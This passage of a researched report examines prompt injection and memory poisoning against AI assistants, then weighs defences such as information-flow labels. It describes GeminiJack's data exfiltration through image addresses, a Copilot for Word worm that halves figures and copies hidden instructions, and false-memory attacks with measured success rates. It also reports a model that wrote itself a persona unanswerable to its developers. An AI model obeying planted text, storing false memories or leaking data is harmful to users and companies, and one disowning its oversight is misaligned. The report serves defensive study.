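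In December 2025, the security company Noma published findings, under the name GeminiJack, that demonstrated the workplace version of this attack against Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. Gemini Enterprise could search a company's email, calendars and documents together. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma explaining that a company chooses in advance which sources the assistant may read, and that the assistant then has lasting access to them for every question. This is a workplace equivalent of limiting an assistant to trusted text, but outsiders could add text to several of the sources.

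Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, reproduces Noma's account of the attack. The attacker shares an ordinary-looking document with someone in the company, or sends an email or a calendar invitation. The text contains an instruction to search for sensitive terms such as "acquisition" and to put the results into an image address on the attacker's server. Later, an employee searches for something routine, such as the fourth-quarter budget. Gemini retrieves the attacker's document along with the real ones, runs the additional searches and includes the image in its answer. When the employee's browser requests the image, it sends the results to the attacker's server.

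The attacker needed the search to retrieve the document, and could achieve this by writing it about a subject that employees often look up. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes an example from Noma in which the document is about budgets and any employee who asks to see the budgets sets off the attack. The attacker could share the document without a notification, so the employee might never have heard of it. The employee would still get the information they asked for and would have little reason to suspect anything.

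Noma's video showed that information could leave a Gemini Enterprise system, which is serious. In the attack Noma describes, the model has to write the stolen text into an image address as part of its answer, and the length of an answer is limited. An attacker could obtain passwords or the terms of a deal this way, but copying years of email would take many answers. Paganini's claim that a single injection could have taken years of email, complete calendars and entire stores of documents therefore seems too strong.

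The accounts disagree about when Noma informed Google. Paganini gives the date as "05/06/25", which could be 6 May or 5 June. SecurityWeek gives May, while Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* give June. Google confirmed in August that it had received the report, and it had resolved the issue by November. Vertex AI Search, a related product, had the same weakness. Google separated it from Gemini Enterprise and changed how both products worked with their retrieval systems. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate. Google has not published the technical details of the fix, according to Sasi Levi of Noma, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether a variation of the attack would still work.

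GeminiJack used the same outbound channel that Google had closed in NotebookLM more than a year earlier. Tenable, another security company, found that Gemini no longer displayed outside images and links as it once had, which ruled out the simplest way of getting data out. A published fix for one product therefore may not cover the same vendor's other assistants. SC Media compares GeminiJack with EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and with a weakness that PromptArmor identified in Slack's assistant.

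### Whether criminals have used these attacks

The thefts from NotebookLM, Notion, Gemini and Gemini Enterprise were all demonstrations. The OECD classes GeminiJack as a hazard rather than an incident because Google fixed the flaw before any reported harm occurred (*Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data*, 2025).

There is good evidence that criminals are trying out planted instructions. The clearest case is the phishing emails that Barracuda analysed, because someone sent them to real recipients. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten instructions that the company's researchers found on live websites, written for purposes such as financial fraud, deleting data and stealing the keys that programs use to log in to online services. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also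 reports planted instructions on real web pages. In August 2026, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

None of this shows that anyone has used a planted instruction to steal a person's notes. Google scanned the public web and found a small number of instructions meant to steal data, and the example it gives looked like a website author's experiment. Some pages contained instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought these simple commands were unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, though it expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both the Google and Forcepoint reports and is gloomier,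 describing the open web as slowly filling up with traps.

Web scans are also a poor way to look for this kind of theft. Google searched an archive of public pages, but the Gemini attacks came in through private emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, which the archive does not include. Victims might not notice the theft either. In the Gemini cases the user received a normal answer, and Noma reported that its attack set off no traditional security tools. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a crime that victims usually discover, such as theft from a bank account.

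An owner deciding which features to switch on can use the demonstrations to judge what each ability puts at risk. The table lists the worst effects the researchers showed.

| Ability | Worst demonstrated effect | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in text | The user received a reply that the attacker had written | Embrace The Red on NotebookLM, 2024; Miggo on Gemini and Google Calendar, January 2026 |
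| Displaying images from outside addresses | The attacker received the text of a hiring tracker, including salary expectations, before the user could reject the edit | PromptArmor on Notion AI, January 2026 |
| Searching the web with full addresses | The attacker received a list of clients with their companies and revenue | CodeIntegrity on Notion 3.0, September 2025 |
| Writing where others can read | The attacker could read a summary of a day's private meetings | Miggo on Gemini and Google Calendar, January 2026 |
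| Searching a whole workplace, combined with displaying images | The attacker received the results of searches across company email, calendars and documents | Noma on Gemini Enterprise, December 2025 |

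## Can the assistant spread a planted instruction through its own writing?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker's text was in the context when the harm happened. It doesn't have to be if the assistant saves its own writing. The assistant can read a stranger's text once and base a summary, an edit or a memory on it. Later it treats what it wrote as the user's own material, even if the original is gone.

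Suppose the owner of the 4,000 notes asks the assistant to condense everything about renting into one note. The assistant reads the owner's reminder, the landlord's email and the clipped article on tenancy law, then saves a note called "Renting: key facts". The owner then deletes the article. Months later, the owner asks how much notice a tenant must give, and the assistant retrieves the summary. If the article gave a false notice period, the summary may repeat it without showing that the figure came from a stranger.

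This kind of mixing would happen often. A quarter of the collection is other people's text, so if the assistant summarises five notes picked at random, the chance that at least one came from outside is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. A real summary would draw on related notes, not random ones, so the figure is only a rough guide. But after a few months of summaries, the owner could no longer find all the outside text by looking for clippings and attachments.

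An assistant summarizing a document will probably preserve a false fact more often than a command, because a summary condenses the document's content and rarely needs to include a sentence addressed to AI systems. An attacker who wants a command to survive has to make the assistant copy it.

Models may also give their own writing extra weight. In August 2026 Willison described an experiment in which researchers led a model to think about sending data to an outside server, then fed the record of that reasoning to another model. Models were much more likely to follow instructions delivered this way. The researchers could not repeat the attack after telling the model providers about it. The experiment is indirect evidence about saved notes, which are not reasoning records.

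### A worm in Word documents

Håkon Måløy (2026) showed in *Context Collapse, Part 3* that an attacker can make an assistant copy a planted instruction. He used Copilot for Word, Microsoft's assistant for drafting and editing documents from source files. He hid the instruction in a Word document in small white type, and Copilot received it as ordinary text.

According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, the instruction was for Copilot to halve every financial figure in the quarterly report it was drafting, then copy the instruction into the new report and hide it there. The copying was presented as a way to track sources and keep the page readable. Copilot did both without telling the user.

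Måløy gives an example of how the instruction could travel through a company:

1. An employee downloads a market analysis from a website they trust, unaware that an attacker has compromised the site.
2. The employee gives the analysis to Copilot as source material for a financial report. Copilot alters the company's internal figures and copies the instruction into the report.
3. The employee shares the report with colleagues, who see a normal internal document.
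4. A colleague uses the report as a source for another one, and Copilot alters the new report and copies the instruction again.

By then the attacker no longer needs the website or the market analysis. Refusing to use outside documents with Copilot would not protect the colleague, because the infected report came from inside the company.

TechRadar reports that Copilot can find the infected file when it searches the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material, so the user doesn't have to select it. A notes-only assistant would search its user's collection in much the same way.

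Unlike a traditional computer worm, this one needs a person's help to spread. Each new copy requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot while an infected file is in the context, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) adds that Måløy did not show the instruction taking effect when someone merely opened or shared the file, and that it found no public evidence of attacks on real organisations.

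How far the instruction would spread depends on the number of later Copilot drafts that use an infected document (n) and the chance that Copilot copies the instruction into any one of them (q). Each infected document produces nq new ones on average. With invented values of 3 for n and 20% for q, the average is 0.6, and a chain would die out after about 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 documents, including the original. If q were 50% instead, the average would be 1.5, and the number of infected documents would tend to grow. A successful demonstration shows that q is above zero, but a company would need to know both n and q to tell whether the instruction would die out or keep spreading. Templates and standard reports would be the most dangerous documents to infect because people reuse them so often.

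Måløy believes his is among the first public demonstrations of an AI worm that spreads through documents in ordinary use of a mainstream commercial office suite. He names an earlier AI worm, Morris II, which researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built in 2024. Its prompt makes a model write another malicious prompt and then carry it out, according to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. The researchers tested the worm on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA, and showed that it could spread between email assistants.

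### Two attempts to stop the worm

Måløy and Microsoft first agreed on 90 days before publication. They extended this twice, to 144 days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft, with videos and the exact prompts |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on a fix |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases a new version of the editing feature, "Edit with Copilot" |
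| 9 April | Måløy confirms that his original wording no longer works, but succeeds with a new instruction that manipulates financial figures |
| 10 April | Microsoft opens a second case |
| 8 June | Microsoft asks for more time, and the two sides move publication to 15 July |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, on GPT-5.6, the newest model available |
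| 28 July | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

The April release stopped one instruction, but Måløy got another past it within six days. The July upgrade relied on a better model to resist the whole class of attack. Måløy's next successful test used an even newer model, so another upgrade of the same kind would not have been enough. He then offered Microsoft two more weeks, TechRadar reports, but the attack still worked when they ended.

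Microsoft said it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". Måløy writes that he reproduced the attack with all of Microsoft's current mitigations in place. Both statements can be true if Microsoft means the particular prompts he sent, but Måløy's account is more useful to customers, who need to know whether other wording works. He withheld the prompts but published the mechanism, reasoning that organisations cannot protect themselves from a risk they have not heard of.

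Måløy thinks the flaw is hard to fix because a model has to read a document to judge whether it is hostile. By then the attacker's words are in the context and can influence the judgement. Giving the check to another model moves the problem to that model. This is a good argument against expecting certainty, but some of the memory defences described below still greatly reduced the number of successful attacks.

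For now, Måløy advises users to treat outside documents as untrusted, review them before giving them to Copilot, and review its output before reusing it. A reader who knows the real figures would notice that Copilot had halved them, but could easily miss the white text and pass it on in the corrected report. Måløy also suggests that generated documents carry a record of their source material, which would help people trace an infection.

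### How a false memory gets into an assistant

The Word worm depends on people reusing documents, whereas the assistant's software retrieves false memories automatically in later conversations. Måløy had already found a flaw of this kind. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, a malicious web page could make the "Summarise with Copilot" feature save a memory that the user did not want. The memory then persisted across the user's web and work sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft has fixed this flaw for all its customers.

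Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often such an attack works and at which stage it fails. They write the user's input as U = (q, d), where q is the request and d is any document that comes with it. If M is the assistant's store of memories, the two steps of the process are

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

In the first conversation, W selects what to save, which changes M to M′. In a later conversation with a new input U′, R selects memories from the store, and the model G uses them to produce the answer y. The attacker controls only part of d and is absent from the later conversation. The attack succeeds only if W saves the attacker's false memory, R selects it, and the answer reflects it.

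A false memory might state that the user prefers a certain brand of drink or always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. Neither would look strange in a list of personal preferences.

The researchers developed the planted text by automated trial and error. One model proposed a template, the researchers tried it on a batch of documents, and another model examined the failures and suggested improvements. The resulting template worked with many documents and many false memories, so an attacker would not have to start over for each victim. The researchers could also make a false memory more likely to be retrieved by rewording it to resemble questions the user would probably ask later.

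The researchers tested the template on 700 pairs, each combining a document with an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, computer code and financial transcripts. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change how the assistant talked, for example by giving it a false belief about the user's preferences. In the other 200, it was to change what the assistant did with its tools. An attempt counted as a success only if another model judged that the saved memory kept the attacker's meaning.

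The table gives results for assistants in which the model itself decides what to save. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers placed false memories in the store and gave the assistant a new task related to them.

| Model | Saved a false memory meant to change conversation | Saved a false memory meant to change actions | Acted on the false memory once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
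| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, but mainly when the false memory was meant to change its actions. It still saved nearly two-thirds of the false memories meant to change its conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the assistants' public websites, where Sonnet 4.6 saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. They chose these from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the attack works on a real product, but not how often a new document would succeed.

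The wording of the planted text greatly affected how often the attack worked. With GPT-5.5, the optimised template succeeded in 99.8% of the conversation tests, while an older method, which puts the false memory inside an invented user review, succeeded in 4.2%. The web instructions described earlier had not been optimised in this way, which may be why they succeeded in only 3.9% of trials when models read them as plain text.

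The rate at which a model saved false memories also depended on the software around it. When a separate program decided what to save, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 99.8% to 75.0% and Sonnet 4.6's from 64.2% to 13.6%. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers placed it in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

### From a saved memory to a changed answer

The 60% to 89% range in the last column is the share of cases in which the assistant acted on a false memory already in its context, according to the paper's results tables. The paper's introduction describes the range as the rate at which the assistant retrieved the false memories, but the tables show a retrieval rate of 94% to 98%. Both ranges apply only to tasks related to the memory. On unrelated tasks, the software retrieved the memory 13% to 18% of the time, and assistants acted on a retrieved memory in 6% to 17% of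 cases.

The whole attack works only if all three stages succeed, so we multiply their success rates. When GPT-5.5 was given a false memory meant to change its conversation, it saved the memory 99.8% of the time, the software retrieved it for 92% of related questions, and the answer reflected it in 54% of those cases. The whole attack therefore works about 50% of the time, half as often as the 99.8% save rate alone might suggest.

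Pulipaka and colleagues calculated these combined rates for all the models. With related questions, the rates ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% for changes to conversation and from 3.0% to 66.0% for changes to actions. With unrelated questions, they never exceeded 5%. A false memory about cloud storage would have little effect on a conversation about cooking, but it could remain in the store until the user asked about backups.

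These rates assume that the user has already given the assistant a document written for this attack. The 4,000-note collection is unlikely to contain one if nobody has targeted its owner. Memory makes such a document more harmful if there is one. An instruction planted in a note has no effect until a search retrieves the note, but some assistants put every stored memory into the context of every conversation, as Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does. If the assistant saves the instruction to memory, reading the note once could affect every later conversation.

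### Other memory studies and the defences they tested

An assistant can acquire a false memory without any command to remember it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) identifies four ways an agent writes to its memory. It may obey an explicit request to save something, follow a developer's standing order to save whatever seems important, summarise a long session, or turn a completed task into a procedure for next time.

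Saved procedures can strengthen an attack over time. Some agents revise these procedures after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed. If an attacker has added a step that sends a copy of each file elsewhere, and it runs without an error, the agent will keep it and build later versions around it.

Dash and colleagues' attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average across two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit, so developers face a tradeoff, since an assistant that remembers more is also more useful.

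In a July study, *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested assistants that watch a user's inbox and turn incoming emails into memories. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the claim and, when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker. The planted text got into memory much more often in this study, about 98% of the time, and took effect about 60% of the time.

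The 98% and GPT-5.5's 99.8% are not directly comparable. Pulipaka and colleagues had to get a model to save something. The agents that Torres and colleagues studied tend to keep every interaction, so the planted text only had to remain when the interaction was converted into a memory. The same would be true of a note assistant that automatically summarised each new clipping.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to survive summarising, which might otherwise remove the attacker's exact words. The attack uses a trigger, a phrase that brings back a false memory when it appears in a later conversation. The trigger resembles a person's or product's name, because models usually keep names when they reword a text, and it is in the same sentence as the false claim so that the software will store them together. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time. In the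 main scenario, the attacker talks to an assistant that several people share, which fits a workplace better than one person's notes, but the paper also describes planting the text in a document or email.

Developers can try to block a false memory when the assistant reads the document, when it saves the memory or when it retrieves it. Pulipaka and colleagues added a plain instruction telling the model not to form memories from outside content. Gemini's rate for conversation goals fell from 88.6% to zero, while GPT-5.5's fell only to 94.6%. They then used an automated method to improve the instruction, and the new version kept every model's rate at or below 6.2% against the original attack. But when they let the attack adapt to this defence, the rate for Kimi-K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6%, while the rates for Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 stayed at zero.

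Wrapping outside text in tags that marked it as untrusted reduced GPT-5.5's rate to 4.6% but left DeepSeek's at 78.8%. A developer who tested one of these defences on a single model could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about another. A model that scanned documents for planted passages scored above 0.96 at locating them.

Scanning works best when the planted text looks like an instruction. Dash and colleagues show that defences designed to detect explicit commands miss attacks that only make a false claim, such as that the colleague has a new address. Wang and colleagues report that their attack still worked against two other common defences. One rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and the other rewords text before the assistant uses it.

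Torres and colleagues combined a stricter policy on what to save with a screen that checks each memory at retrieval. They report that this greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. Checking twice is sensible, because a sentence that looks harmless in an email may look more suspicious when it is about to change where a confidential message goes. But the screen still has to detect the false memory. A rule against saving anything from outside documents works without detecting an attack, but the software can enforce it only if it labels text derived from those documents.

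None of these defences removes a false memory that is already stored. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes tools that show a customer's security staff when Copilot's memory changes and let them search for and remove AI-related data. An individual owner would have to read through the saved memories, and might well accept a false one that resembled a preference they had mentioned.

### Companies that plant memories to promote themselves

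Businesses have already tried to plant memories in assistants used by the public. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (February 2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, as the visitor expects, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

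Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. The companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts told the assistant to remember a whole paragraph of advertising copy. Website owners could create the buttons with ready-made software, which its makers advertised as a way to be cited more often in AI answers.

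These figures are for attempts, and Microsoft writes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a biased recommendation is invented. The count may also be incomplete, because Microsoft looked at links in 60 days of email traffic and would have missed buttons that nobody had emailed. Still, promotion is a plausible use of the method, because Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial manipulation was among the easiest kinds of goal to plant.

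The buttons also get around a defence that checks only documents. The company's words reach the model as the user's message, which it is supposed to follow, so marking web pages and files as untrusted would make no difference. If the assistant has a memory and accepts links of this kind, limiting it to the user's notes would not help either, because that restriction applies to what the assistant reads from storage, not to what arrives as the user's request.

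A company that plants such a memory may unintentionally help a later attacker. Many of these websites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to treat a site as authoritative may also trust what strangers post there.

Owners can reduce the risk by checking where such a button leads before clicking it and by reviewing their assistant's saved memories from time to time. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may reveal a planted memory, but a model can produce plausible reasons for a recommendation whatever its real origin, so the list of memories is better evidence.

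### Instructions that a model wrote for itself

An assistant can also write an unwanted instruction into its own records when nobody has planted one. This happened during compaction, which agents use on tasks too long for the model's context. When the context is nearly full, the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary instead of the full record.

An attacker can exploit compaction, when the model summarises its context. Dash and colleagues point out that the prompts for these summaries usually don't ask the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. An attacker can repeat a false claim in several documents so that the model treats it as important and keeps it in the summary. The attacker can also make a document long enough to fill the context, which forces the model to summarise while the planted text is there.

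Willison quotes a September 2026 report from OpenAI of a case with no attacker. During training, a model was adding a feature to an existing program. After summarising its progress, it added a paragraph of instructions to itself that had nothing to do with the task. In them, it described itself as free of the roles that bind other chatbots and not answerable to companies or governments. It also wrote that it regarded the user as an equal and loved human art and the natural world.

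The model then went back to work and did not mention the new persona. A later summary left it out, and OpenAI observed no difference in the model's behaviour. OpenAI says such additions were extremely rare and occurred in a separate training run from the one that produced its Astra model. Willison describes the models as "deliberately subverting themselves", but the passages he quotes report only what the model wrote and did next, which does not establish intent.

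## Can trust follow who wrote the text instead of where it is stored?

Attacks through saved summaries and memories work because the saved text no longer shows where it came from. The obvious fix is to record who wrote each piece of text and what it was derived from, and to base trust on that record instead of on the folder. The notes-only idea falsely assumes that the assistant reads only what the user or a trusted person wrote. Tracking the origin of text is the strongest version of that idea because it tries to make the assumption true.

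Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises against combining untrusted text, private data and the power to act in one unsupervised session. It gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that writes and runs code across a company's internal systems. This assistant needs private data and the power to make changes, so its developers keep out untrusted text by filtering every data source by "author-lineage". Meta does not define the term, but it presumably means a record of everyone who contributed to a text. People review items that the filter has blocked by mistake and release them to the assistant. Meta reports no test of this design.

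Of the 4,000 notes, the filter would admit the 3,000 that the owner typed and block the other 1,000. If the owner asked when the lease ends, the assistant could read the owner's reminder but not the landlord's email, which is better evidence. The owner could release blocked notes after checking them, but checking all 1,000 at a minute each would take about 17 hours, and someone who read only the visible page would miss hidden text. So the filter improves security by removing much of what makes the collection useful. A better design would let the assistant use the landlord's email as information but not take instructions from it.

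### Biba's levels and Clark and Wilson's checked procedures

Security researchers had studied this problem long before language models. In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation described a way to protect the integrity of data, meaning its protection from improper changes. He gave every process (a running program) and every item of data a level of trust. If I(p) is the level of process p and I(d) is the level of data d, his strict policy has two main rules:

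p may read d only if I(d) ≥ I(p)

p may write d only if I(p) ≥ I(d).

The read rule keeps bad data from influencing a trusted process. The write rule keeps a less trusted process from altering trusted data.

Limiting the assistant to trusted notes applies Biba's read rule, with the assistant as the trusted process. This protects the assistant only if the write rule also holds, but saving a web clipping breaks one of the two rules. A web clipper copies text from the web, which has a low integrity level, into the collection, which has a high one. A clipper running at the high level may not read the page, and one running at the low level may not write to the collection.

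Biba also described a more flexible policy, the low-water mark. A process p may read any data d, but its level I(p) then becomes min(I(p), I(d)), the lower of the two levels. The assistant could read a clipped recipe but could not edit a trusted note afterwards. The level never rises, so by the end of a long session the assistant could usually do very little.

Dongol (2026) analysed a similar rule for AI agents in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* and checked the proofs by computer. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call. Dongol compares this agent with an imaginary one that carries out the same plan using a model that never obeys untrusted text. He proves that planted instructions cannot make the agent reveal anything to the attacker that the imaginary agent would not also reveal. The proof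 assumes that each instruction triggers a single tool call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

Withdrawing the sending tool protects private data only if it happens before the agent has both that data and a hostile email. If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then loses the tool, the model can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Even if the agent loses the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, the model could already have sent any private data the agent held earlier. Dongol also warns that software which refuses every tool call would pass his test, so a developer has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

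David Clark and David Wilson, writing in 1987 about commercial computing, started from the fact that a business has to process data from outsiders, such as orders and invoices. They therefore required that such data pass through a certified procedure before it counts as trusted. For any possible input, the procedure must either produce a valid item or reject the input. For example, an order-entry program might check that the product exists and that the quantity is a positive whole number.

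In their terms, saving a clipping is an unchecked upgrade, because outside text gains the status of the user's own notes without passing through any such procedure. A note program could add one, but it would be hard to certify. A program can easily confirm that a monthly rent is a number, but no one knows how to write one that accepts every harmless paragraph of English and rejects every paragraph that might redirect a language model.

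### How FIDES and CaMeL check labels before a tool call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied these ideas to language models. Their system, FIDES, gives each piece of data an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If the software derives z from x and y, the label of z is the join of the two, written

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where T ⊔ U = U.

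A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the text, and the join of two labels is the union of their lists. The label on the summary of the renting notes would list the owner, the landlord and the article's author.

FIDES also labels data with the people who may read it. The join of two such labels keeps only the readers they share. If the owner and partner may read one note, and the owner and accountant may read another, only the owner may read a summary of both.

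Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the renting notes, to be emailed to their partner. A FIDES-style assistant could handle the request as follows:

1. The software treats the owner's request as trusted. It searches the collection and returns each note with its labels.
2. It shows the owner's reminder to the planning model, which chooses the tool calls. It stores the landlord's email and the clipped article in variables, and the planning model sees only the variables' names.
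3. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise the variables. The software stores the summary in a new variable and labels it untrusted.
4. The planning model requests an email, taking the partner's address from the owner's request and giving the name of the variable that holds the summary.
5. Before anything leaves, ordinary program code checks that the decision to send and the address came from a trusted context, and that the partner may read the notes. If either check fails, the software does not send the email.

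An instruction in the landlord's email cannot change the address, because the planning model never reads the email. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack. Costa and colleagues credit the two-model arrangement to a 2023 proposal by Willison.

Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on the hidden text, as when the owner asks the assistant to add an inspection to the calendar if the landlord's email requests one. FIDES can have the separate model answer yes or no and show the planning model only that answer. This resembles Clark and Wilson's checked procedure, because a program can confirm that the answer is one of two permitted values. An attacker can then influence only one bit of information, which is too little to hold a planted instruction but enough to give the wrong answer to an important question.

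CaMeL, another 2025 system, also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains the main difference between CaMeL and FIDES. In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what tools return during the task. In FIDES, the planning model may choose to read a variable in full, but its context then becomes untrusted and it loses access to some tools. CaMeL's stricter separation makes the plan harder to attack, but it rules out tasks in which the assistant must read something before deciding what to do.

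Neither system guarantees that a summary is true. An instruction in the article could make the separate model report a false notice period, and the software would deliver it to the right person. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes this as a failure that controls on the assistant's actions do not address, because the attack succeeds once someone believes the untrusted data. A developer could also require the body of the email to be trusted, but then the assistant could not send any summary that drew on outside notes.

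The separate model can also mix private data into its answer. Dongol assumes that an attacker who controls the answer can use everything the software passes to that model, including secrets. If the planning model gave the separate model the landlord's email and the owner's bank details, then sent the answer to the landlord, the answer could contain the bank details. The integrity check might allow this because the owner had asked for a reply. The label for permitted readers would stop it if the software had recorded the bank details as private.

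### What the labels stopped and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running on GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

That zero depends on two choices the researchers made. First, they labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered exactly the fields that were attacked. The developers of a real note program would not know in advance where an attacker will write. Second, the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand. Before the correction, it showed three successful attacks against FIDES. The kinds of attack they excluded include those that altered text without changing the agent's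 actions or leaking private data. The false notice period would be an attack of this kind.

The checks also prevented many legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when no one was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
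| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments with equal weight, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the basic agent with checks 42%, and FIDES 50%. The paper emphasises the gain of 8 percentage points over the basic agent with checks, but someone deciding whether to protect an existing assistant would care more about the loss of 34 points. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for systems of this kind at up to 30%, which is less than the GPT-4o figures show for banking and Slack. Better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o, because o1 was better at working with variables.

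A better model cannot remove all of the loss. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the checks blocked them by design. The owner of the notes would have the same problem if they asked the assistant to do everything on a checklist from the letting agency, because the software cannot tell a checklist the owner wants to follow from one an attacker wrote.

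Chang and colleagues tested CaMeL in 2026 with a more recent model. They took 40 AgentDojo attacks that had all failed and had a model rewrite them so that each concerned the same subject as the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition and changed only content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded against the unprotected assistant and one succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 11 of the 40 user tasks. A filter that used a language model to remove suspected instructions let three attacks through and completed 36 tasks. The difference of two attacks is too small to rank the defences on security, but the filter completed far more tasks.

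### Asking the user to endorse a text

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that comparisons like these are unfair to label checks. Many real agents ask the user to approve every important action, so the unprotected agent in the table would need a person to watch it. An agent with label checks needs approval only for actions that break a rule. On AgentDojo, even a basic agent with label checks needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals and completed at least as many tasks.

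PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES, gives the planning model the labels and rules that apply, so the model can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without human help than FIDES did, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a protected tool, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This would solve the problem of the letting agency's checklist, and a clipping would become trusted only when the user deliberately endorses it, instead of being upgraded without a check.

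The user replaces Clark and Wilson's certified procedure, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads. Kolluri and colleagues counted approval requests in tests without attacks and assumed that the user would approve them, so their figures measure how often the agent interrupts the user, not how often the user would notice an attack. Chang and colleagues add that endorsement works only if the screen shows the same content that the agent will receive. For a PDF, that means the extracted text, and even then the user might not recognise a carefully worded instruction as an attack.

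### Keeping the label when the assistant saves a note

Labels in the context disappear when the assistant writes to a file, unless the software saves them too. In *DualView*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found this gap in earlier systems that keep untrusted text away from the planning model. When an agent saves untrusted text to a file and later reads it back, the system can treat it as trusted. The renting summary could become trusted this way if the assistant saved it as an ordinary note.

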